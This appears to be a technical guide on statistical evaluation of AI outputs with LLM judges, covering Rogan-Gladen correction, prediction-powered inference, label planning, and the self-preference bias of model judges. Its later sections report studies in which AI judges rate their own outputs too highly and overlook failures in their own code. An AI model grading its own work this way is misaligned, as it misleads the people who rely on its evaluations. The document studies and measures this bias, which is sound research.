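| Cost per summary | $0.05 | $0.15 | $90 |

The workflow costs 10 cents more per document and yields 8 more acceptable summaries per hundred, so each additional acceptable summary costs $1.25. That is cheap if a bad summary takes an editor half an hour to fix.

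Reports should compare costs for the same unit of work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of each AI researcher at about $4 an hour for model use and each human researcher at $150, almost forty times as much. But the costs per project are close. Five agents working in parallel for up to 48 hours cost up to $960, and a person working the limit of eight hours costs $1,200. The $4 doesn't cover the computing time the agents needed to train models.

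The company named lift as its primary comparison in advance, so the intervals below are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction if both intervals should contain their true values 95% of the time. The correction would widen the W − H interval to about −25 to 1.5.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, W − D (primary) | 8 points | −2.6 to 18.3 |
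| Workflow against expert, W − H | −12 points | −23.4 to −0.1 |
| Gap closed | 40% | −17% to 96% |
| Win rate against direct generation | 57.5% | 49% to 66% |
| Non-inferior to expert, 5-point margin | Not shown | – |
| Cost per additional acceptable summary | $1.25 | $0.55 to no upper limit |

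## Combining a few human labels with many model judgments

The company needs about 335 documents for a good chance of detecting an 8-point lift, which means 670 summaries and 112 hours of human grading. A model judge could grade them all in about four hours for $34. Its errors would distort the scores, but a smaller set of human grades can correct for them. The saving is modest. With a judge like the one in the example below, even unlimited model judgments would make each human grade as informative as at most about 1.6 human grades without the judge.

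### How judge errors distort a score

Let θ be the true share of a system's summaries that are acceptable. Suppose the judge has the error rates from Lee and colleagues' example, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The share it accepts overall, p, combines the acceptable summaries it rightly accepts with the unacceptable ones it lets through:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

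| Source of the summaries | Truly acceptable | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 58% | 64.8% |
| Workflow | 66% | 69.6% |
| Expert | 78% | 76.8% |

The true lift of 8 points now measures as 4.8 points. Each additional point of true quality raises p by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 0.6 here, so every difference between systems shrinks to 60% of its real size. The judge overstates scores when θ is below 75% and understates them when θ is above 75%, so the expert's score drops by a point while the other two scores rise. Gap closed is still 40%, but only if the judge errs at the same rates on all three sources.

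Judging more summaries doesn't correct for the judge's errors. Ten thousand verdicts on direct generation would only estimate the judge's acceptance rate, 64.8%, more precisely. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 judged items and these error rates, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of θ.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

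If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, the formula can run backwards. Solving it for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the workflow, this gives (0.696 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 66%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

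In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and those estimates have errors of their own. Suppose the judge grades n outputs, and the calibration set has m₁ truly acceptable outputs and m₀ truly unacceptable ones. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

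The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of judged outputs, uncertainty about the specificity, and uncertainty about the sensitivity. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² multiplies all three by 2.8 when J is 0.6 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 calibration items give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points when there are unlimited judged outputs, equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that accepts 30% of outputs. That figure is a poor guide for planning. A judge with this specificity accepts 30% of outputs even when all of them are bad, so the corrected score is zero, and the method shortens the interval by cutting off the part below zero. For a workflow with a true score of 66%, the same formula gives an interval about 16 points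 wide with 200 items, and getting it under 10 points would take roughly 540.

The split between acceptable and unacceptable items can also be adjusted. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a pilot of about ten of each, estimating the judge's error rates, and then setting

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The rule puts more labels where the judge errs more often and where its errors affect the score more. For the workflow, the ratio of unacceptable to acceptable summaries is 0.76, so 200 labels would be split into 86 unacceptable summaries and 114 acceptable ones. This shortens the interval by less than 1% compared with an equal split. The rule is also hard to follow for summaries, because a person has to grade them before anyone knows which are unacceptable, so it suits an evaluator who already has graded work.

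The same people could grade a random sample of the workflow's summaries without using the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a better estimate than this. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even when θ is 50%, the most favourable value. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The example's judge doesn't meet it at any value of θ when the calibration items are a random sample.

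### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Write Y for the human verdict on an output and Ŷ for the judge's, each 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The true score is the average of Y, and

average of Y = average of Ŷ + average of (Y − Ŷ)

The average human score equals the average judge score plus the average human-judge difference. The evaluator can estimate the first term from thousands of judged outputs, and the second from a few that people have also graded. Suppose the judge accepts 69.6% of 1,000 workflow summaries. On 100 others, drawn at random, it accepts 69 and people accept 65. The average difference is −4 points, so the estimated human acceptance rate is 65.6%. On average over repeated samples, this estimate equals the true human acceptance rate, whatever errors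 the judge makes.

It can still be imprecise. A poor judge disagrees with people often, which makes the differences noisy, sometimes noisier than the human verdicts themselves. The tuned version, known as PPI++, lets the evaluator rely on the judge less:

estimate = average of Y on labelled outputs + λ × (average of Ŷ on unlabelled outputs − average of Ŷ on labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In between, the judge checks whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. If it accepts a larger share of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, and the estimate moves up. With m labelled and n unlabelled outputs, the estimate's variance is smallest when λ is the covariance of Y and Ŷ divided by (1 + m/n) times the variance of Ŷ. For the workflow, this value is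 about 0.58.

The table gives the standard error of the workflow's score under each method, with 100 human labels on a random sample and 1,000 more summaries graded only by the judge.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.5 points |
| PPI | 4.3 points |
| Tuned PPI | 3.8 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge's verdicts. More generally, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method has a smaller variance than optimally tuned PPI. Both results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all the outputs.

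Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The average 90% interval for a win rate was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and they seem to have contributed nothing, because an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been narrower, at about 0.23 to 0.26.

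PPI also works unchanged on ratings from 1 to 5, but for these ratings Rogan-Gladen needs a table of how often the judge gives each rating for each true rating, and enough human-graded examples of every rating to fill it in.

### Where the labels may come from

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the outputs being scored, but the share of acceptable outputs can differ. PPI assumes that the average difference between human and judge labels is the same on both sets. That average depends on the share of acceptable outputs, so a change in the share can violate PPI's assumption.

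Suppose the company has a calibration set from an earlier project, in which half of the summaries were acceptable. The judge would accept 60% of the summaries in that set, so the average difference between human and judge labels is −10 points. Adding this to the judge's 69.6% acceptance rate for the workflow gives 59.6%, which is more than six points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 from the same old set, gives the correct 66%. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason.

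The Rogan-Gladen assumption can fail too. If the unacceptable summaries in the old set had blatant faults, the judge would have caught most of them, and its measured specificity would be higher than its specificity on the workflow's subtler mistakes. PPI should be the default because, with human labels on a fresh random sample of the workflow's outputs, it needs no assumption about how the judge errs. Rogan-Gladen is for cases where the only available labels come from somewhere else.

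### Correcting the lift

To estimate the lift, the company can apply tuned PPI to differences between the two systems. People grade both summaries of each labelled document, and D is the workflow's grade minus direct generation's, so it is 1, 0 or −1. D̂ is the same difference calculated from the judge's verdicts. The formula above applies, with D and D̂ in place of Y and Ŷ. Using differences keeps the benefit of pairing, which an interval from human labels alone already has. Arawjo's software takes the same approach and provides PPI versions of nine common significance tests, including paired ones.

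People have to grade summaries from both systems because the judge's error rates may differ between them. If they do, a Rogan-Gladen correction fitted on one system and reused for the other can reverse the sign of the estimated difference between the systems (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

A judge helps less in estimating the lift than in estimating a single system's score. For example, the two systems received different verdicts on 28 of the company's 100 graded documents. Suppose the judge's errors on the two summaries of a document are independent, and the judge alone has graded another 1,000 documents.

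| Method | Standard error of the lift |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.2 points |
| PPI | 5.9 points |
| Tuned PPI, λ = 0.40 | 4.6 points |

D̂ contains the judge's errors on two summaries instead of one, while the real difference is zero on most documents, so untuned PPI makes the estimate less precise. With tuning, the 95% interval for the lift is about −1 to 17 points, compared with −2 to 18 without the judge. If the judge tends to be lenient or harsh on both summaries of a document, those errors partly cancel and the judge narrows the interval more.

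The extra 1,000 documents would cost about $200 to summarise with both systems and $100 to judge. The company would get the precision of 132 graded documents while grading only 100, which saves nearly 11 hours. This is worth the money if the company has another 1,000 documents of the same kind.

### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated a limit on how much model judgments can add to human labels. If the human's and the model's verdicts have correlation ρ, tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI) with unlimited model judgments is as precise as human grading alone with 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels. They proved that no unbiased method can do better when verdicts are pass or fail and the labelled outputs are a random sample.

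For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]. When the example's judge grades direct generation, ρ² is 0.2436 × 0.36 / 0.2281, or 0.38, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. For the lift, ρ² is 0.27 and the factor is below 1.4. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would raise the factor for direct generation's score to about 5.

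The title result is that ρ² can't exceed one half, and the factor can't exceed two, if the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the system it grades. For example, suppose 10 of a system's 100 outputs are bad, and the judge flags all 10 but also flags 10 good ones. The judge and the system are each right 90% of the time, but half of the judge's flags are false alarms, so its count of flags is a poor guide to the number of bad outputs. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8.

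Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, by grading one model against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The factor was below two, often well below, except when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's stated probability for each answer, instead of a yes or no, raised the factor somewhat. With these probabilities and Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5.

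All these models are old. Today's judges are much more accurate, but so are the systems they evaluate, and the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's. The limit matters most to a builder who uses the same model to write and to judge.

The limit doesn't apply where checking work is much easier than doing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Checking a summary's figures against the report is probably easier than choosing what to include, so a judge might greatly reduce the labels needed to measure factual errors but not omissions. The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the example, which agrees with people on about 82% of direct generation's summaries, while only 58% of direct generation's summaries are acceptable. That judge still reduces the labels needed by less than a factor of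 two, because a large reduction isn't guaranteed even when the limit doesn't apply.

### Why agreement is not enough

A judge's rate of agreement with people, which builders often cite to justify using it, limits its bias much less than it seems to. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of verdicts for each of two systems could score one 10 points too high, if all its errors there are wrongful acceptances, and the other 10 points too low, if all its errors there are wrongful rejections. Dorner and colleagues conclude that with an agreement rate of r, raw judge scores can reliably rank only systems whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). To be sure of ranking two systems 8 points apart, the company would need agreement above 96% on both.

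This is a worst case, but milder versions occur in practice. When Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, supplied the answer key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. A judge of this kind underrates systems most when they outperform it, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own answers are wrong.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a saving either. If a system succeeds nine times in ten and a judge accepts nine outputs in ten at random, the judge will agree with the human labels 82% of the time and its average score will match the system's success rate. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good, so ρ is zero.

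In Arawjo's simulations, for many agreement measures on numeric ratings, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false positive at levels usually called "almost perfect" agreement. In one demonstration, a researcher relying on a real judge validated at "substantial agreement" would have published a difference that didn't exist. Arawjo therefore advises against running any significance test on raw judge scores, and suggests reporting ρ² instead. As a rule of thumb, he considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 (a maximum saving of 1.67 times) and too poor to use below 0.2 (1.25 times). The example's judge falls between these thresholds, with a ρ² of 0.38 for a score and 0.27 for the lift.

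### Planning the number of human grades

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same mathematics into a planning formula. Let n* be the number of items people would have to grade if there were no judge, and N the number the judge will grade. Rearranged, the formula for the number of human grades, n, is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

As N grows, n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²) but never below it. In Kim's example, with a ρ² of 0.7, a study that would need 200 human reviews needs 65 if the judge grades 2,000 items. The floor is 60, so judging another 20,000 would save at most five more reviews. Extra judging also saves very little when the judge is weak. With a ρ² of 0.1, in a study that would need 100 human reviews, doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 saves three reviews.

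For the company's lift, n* is 335 documents and ρ² is 0.27. If the judge grades 1,100 documents, people still have to grade about 267 of them, or 534 summaries. That is 136 fewer summaries than they would have to grade without the judge.

The formula requires a value for ρ² before the study begins, so it has to be estimated from a pilot. If a small pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few human grades and miss its target precision. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

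The judge may also be less reliable on some kinds of item, and people can then grade more of those. In one of Kim's examples, there are 500 items of each of two kinds, and ρ² is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The best plan to match 200 human reviews takes 94 grades, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Spreading the grades evenly would take about 101, so the best plan saves only 7%. The saving reached 12.9% in Kim's most lopsided comparison and was barely 2% when the two kinds differed less. Avoiding a bad allocation matters more, since grading 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second is also a valid design but takes 195 grades.

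### Tests, bounds and choosing items

A client may ask for a guarantee rather than an estimate, for example that no more than 40% of summaries are unacceptable. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit into a limit on the judge's rejection rate. The judge in the example rejects 70% of unacceptable summaries and 10% of acceptable ones, so if 40% of summaries were unacceptable, it would reject 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. The test uses a threshold below 34% to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates and in the sample. With 100 human labels and 1,000 judged summaries, the workflow passes only if the judge rejects fewer than about 27%. The judge rejects 30.4%, so the workflow doesn't pass, although only 34% of its summaries are actually unacceptable, which is within the client's limit.

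In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this test beat a test on human labels alone only when the judge was good enough, and tests based on PPI usually beat both. A version given the judge's true error rates did better still. They call the difference the "oracle gap", and it measures what the evaluator loses by estimating those rates from a few labels. They describe the protection against wrongly passing a bad system as guaranteed in finite samples, but their theorem includes error terms that disappear only as the number of labels grows, so the guarantee is approximate when there are very few labels.

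Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to narrow that gap by ruling out implausible error rates. Their method uses the human labels to estimate a likely range for each of the judge's error rates. It then finds the system failure rate that best fits all the human and judge verdicts while keeping the judge's error rates within those ranges. This reduces variance but adds a small bias. On real data, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned PPI and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. In their analysis of fixed limits on the error rates, the bias doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so the advantage eventually disappears.

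*Metric Match* also selects items for people to label, but it does so to estimate how well a judge's ratings correlate with human ratings. It draws 20 random subsets and, in each, measures how well the judge correlates with other models. It then sends people the subset where that correlation is closest to its value on the full set. Across 15 datasets, *Metric Match* had 18.7% less error than random selection and needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. Its estimate is useful for deciding whether a judge is fit to use. However, the method deliberately gives up unbiasedness, so its labels shouldn't be treated as a random sample in a PPI estimate.

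### Spending 200 labels

Suppose the company can pay for 200 human grades, about 33 hours of work, and has roughly 1,100 documents. Its main question is still whether the workflow beats direct generation. A sensible plan would be:

1. Grade both summaries of 10 documents, and use those 20 labels to choose a judge and settle its prompt. Leave them out of the final estimate.
2. Draw 90 other documents at random and have people grade both summaries of each, without knowing which system wrote which.
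3. Run the fixed judge on both summaries of every remaining document, including those 90.
4. Estimate the lift with tuned PPI on the differences, and report the estimate from human labels alone beside it.

Step 1 uses separate labels because a judge chosen for its agreement with a set of labels will look better on that set than it really is. Feng and colleagues require either separate data for choosing the judge or a correction for the number of judges tried. Twenty labels are too few to tell a good judge from a slightly better one, but enough to catch a judge that accepts everything or misreads the grading rule.

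Step 2 uses a plain random sample because oversampling the documents on which the judge's two verdicts differ, then reweighting, would reduce the variance by less than 3% here. The sample of 90 documents is also well above Arawjo's minimum of 15 human-labelled items for a PPI correction. The tuning weight λ is estimated and can be erratic with few labels, so his software pulls it towards a more stable value.

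With the example's judge, the lift would have a standard error of 4.8 points. A measured lift of 8 points would have an interval of about −1 to 17, so 200 labels would probably not settle the question. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same plan would give an interval of about 1.5 to 14.5. Improving the judge would therefore help the company much more than any reallocation of its labels.

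This plan doesn't grade any of the expert's summaries. If the company also wants to know how close the workflow comes to the expert, it can grade three summaries for each of 60 documents instead of two for each of 90. The standard error would rise to 5.8 points for the lift and would be 5.3 points for the expert's score. A model judge can do little to reduce the expert's standard error, because it would need hundreds more expert summaries to grade, and each costs $90.

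## Judges that err differently on different kinds of output

So far, the example's judge has had the same sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.7) on every summary, whoever or whatever wrote it. Its raw scores are 64.8% for direct generation, 69.6% for the workflow and 76.8% for the expert. These scores understate the differences but still give the true gap closed, 4.8/12.0 or 40%.

Suppose instead that the judge rejects more of the expert's good summaries, perhaps because people write more tersely than models, and its sensitivity on human work falls to 0.8. It then accepts 69.0% of the expert's summaries (0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.3). The workflow, at 69.6%, appears to have closed 114% of the gap and surpassed the expert, even though the expert is actually 12 points better.

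An error in this direction is plausible. In Epoch AI's tests on real work, models rated their own output above better human work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. Long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Neither finding gives a sensitivity, so the 0.8 is an assumption that a company could check only by having people grade human work.

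### A false gain

Unequal error rates can also produce an apparent lift when the workflow is no better than direct generation. Suppose the workflow only polishes the prose, so 58% of its summaries are acceptable, the same as for direct generation. The polish hides faults, and the judge's specificity on the workflow's summaries drops to 0.6. The judge then accepts 69.0% of them (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.4), a raw gain of 4.2 points over direct generation.

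If the company then corrects the scores using calibration data only from direct outputs, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the workflow (0.69 − 0.3)/0.6, or 65%, and the false gain grows to 7.0 points. The formula enlarges the difference to undo shrinkage from the judge's errors, but here those errors created the difference. With labels from the workflow's own outputs, the company would have found the specificity of 0.6 and calculated (0.69 − 0.4)/0.5, which is 58%.

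Using one system's labels to correct another's scores is called shared calibration. It is tempting because a builder can label one system's outputs once and reuse the error rates for every later version. Fiedler derives the bias this causes in large samples:

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here θ is the true score of the system without labels, each difference is the judge's rate on that system minus its rate on the labelled one, and J is Youden's J on the labelled system. In the example, the formula gives 0.42 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 7 points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not solve this problem. Fiedler shows that a PPI estimate using another system's labels is unbiased only if the judge's error rates match between the two systems and the estimate's weight λ equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

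### Checking J and ΔJ

Fiedler recommends checking two quantities before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each system, since a low value makes the corrections unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the two systems' J values. If its confidence interval excludes zero, the systems shouldn't share calibration data.

Fiedler simulated the effect of a mismatch between two systems with a true difference of 5 points, holding J at 0.3 for one and raising it step by step for the other. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. Tuned PPI with labels from both systems stayed comparatively stable. In a second set of simulations, ΔJ was only 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals still missed the truth too often at moderate values of J, and missed it more often as J fell.

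However, few companies have enough labels to estimate ΔJ well. In the false-gain example, J is 0.6 for direct generation and 0.5 for the workflow. With 100 human labels per system, the 95% interval for ΔJ would be about ±0.23 around the estimate, so it would usually include zero. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take nearly 1,100 labels per system, and a company with that many could measure the lift without a judge.

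A ΔJ of zero doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either. Suppose the judge is more lenient on the workflow, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65. J is still 0.6, so ΔJ is zero, but the bias formula gives a false gain of 8.3 points. A judge that favours one source accepts more of its good and bad outputs alike, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and these changes can cancel out in J. Fiedler describes a ΔJ interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient, and also asks evaluators to report sensitivity and specificity. The differences in those two rates between sources are a more useful check than ΔJ.

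In a real case from Fiedler's results, the judge Mistral Large had a specificity 0.16 lower and a sensitivity slightly higher for one model than for the other on engineering questions. The interval for ΔJ included zero. The true difference between the models was 1.2 points, but the shared correction gave an estimate of 20.8 points.

### Confident answers in the wrong direction

The engineering questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key provides the ground truth. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each answer with its final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, only Qwen's answers had labels, as if Qwen were an established system and Gemma 3 a new one.

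The worst results were in biology, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives each estimate of that difference, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
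| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Correcting with shared labels made a wrong answer much worse, and the intervals excluded zero. Using separate labels for each model removed this false confidence but made the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to use. Tuned PPI got the direction right with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, though its estimates were about three times too large. Tuned PPI relies mostly on the human labels when a judge provides little information, so the overestimate probably reflects which questions happened to be in the calibration set.

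The two checks indicated a problem in biology, where J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen, and both intervals for ΔJ excluded zero. They indicated no problem in mathematics, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The models were within 0.3 points of each other in mathematics, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The mathematics result may be the more worrying of the two because workflow evaluations often have to measure differences of a few points.

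Gemma 4 31B accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 98% of Qwen's, so the biology failure doesn't come from a judge favouring models from its own family. Error rates can differ between sources for reasons nobody has identified, which is a good reason to measure them.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A better-documented cause is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score output from itself or its model family higher than the quality warrants. Builders introduce it when they grade a workflow with the same model that runs it.

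Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the DBG score, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which a trusted gold judge picks that answer. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the gold judge preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, meaning that it slightly underrated its own answers, even though it picked them more often than Llama did as judge (50.0%).

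The gold judge in that paper was a panel of three other language models. On 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from the annotators. DBG scores of two or three points are therefore hard to interpret. A builder who already has human preferences for some pairs can use them as the gold verdict instead of relying on a panel that may be biased.

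The DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the two systems are. If a bias raises a judge's odds of choosing its own answer by 65% and the gold win rate is 50%, the judge's rate rises to 62%, for a DBG score of 12 points. If the gold win rate is 95%, the same bias adds only 2 points. Two judges' DBG scores are therefore comparable only when their gold win rates are similar.

### Rubrics that a program can check

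In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether precise grading rules, which leave less room for taste, remove self-preference. They used twelve models as both writers and judges. A program can check whether an output meets each requirement in IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as "no commas", and in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it passed outputs that failed a requirement. They then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for models from other families.

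On LiveCodeBench, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code, gpt-oss-120b 6 times and GPT-5 20 times. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 may change scores very little, because GPT-5 rarely passed bad code from any model. It was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, matching the true result on 97% of verdicts. A strong model's bugs may also be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but still between 7 and 15 in the other three, so harder bugs explain part of the overall ratio but not most of it.

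The effect on scores is easier to see on HealthBench, which grades medical chat answers against criteria written by people. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than a panel of five judges did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. Neither Llama model favoured itself by this study's ratio. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, so a company grading summaries should expect more self-preference in scores for tone than in scores for correct figures. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two outputs than when they checked each output against a list.

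### Medical answers

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were unlabelled and in random order. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, writing better answers does not raise a model's score.

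On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

An eighth of the average bias of 1.22 places comes from the other judges, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move someone else's down. Judges therefore lift their own answers by about 1.07 places compared with a neutral ranking. A judge's bias is also limited by how highly the others already rank its answers. The other judges put Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its seemingly moderate bias of 0.97 is about as large as it could be.

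Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on whether we compare scores or ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It seems to be a strict grader that is less strict with its own answers.

These results show that an answer's author and other judges disagree about it in a consistent direction. They don't show who is right, because the physicians' blinded review is incomplete. In 200 simulated consultations, the same models ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher, depending on length.

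Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that some judges favour other models' answers over their own. They collected answers to 100 tasks from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them out of 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one twice, with the order swapped. Its self-preference score was the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at +0.31, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at −0.23.

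The negative scores may not mean that judges are biased against their own answers. The baseline counts every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. It can't remove a general preference, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge with that preference would appear biased against its own answers if they were short. Comparing several judges' verdicts on the same text, as the medical study did, is a better way to isolate the bias of the model that wrote it.

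### Why judges might favour their own text

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. A model assigns a high probability to text like its own, and judges may mistake predictable text for good text. If that were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when a judge's own outputs and other models' outputs are equally predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48. It fell to 1.03 on HealthBench, but these judges showed almost no self-preference there on average, so there was little for familiarity to explain.

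Judges may also recognise their own writing. When Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written a piece of code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own code that it recognised and 0.72 for the rest. The association is strong, but a judge may simply claim code that looks right to it. Knowing who wrote an answer doesn't seem to explain the bias. When Ansari and colleagues put names on the answers for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

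The evidence on length is contradictory. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but judges showed less self-preference on their longer answers. In the simulated consultations, judges showed more self-preference on their longer answers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models handled customer complaints, and GPT-5, as judge, gave longer replies lower scores. Length clearly affects some judges on some tasks, but it can't explain self-preference in general.

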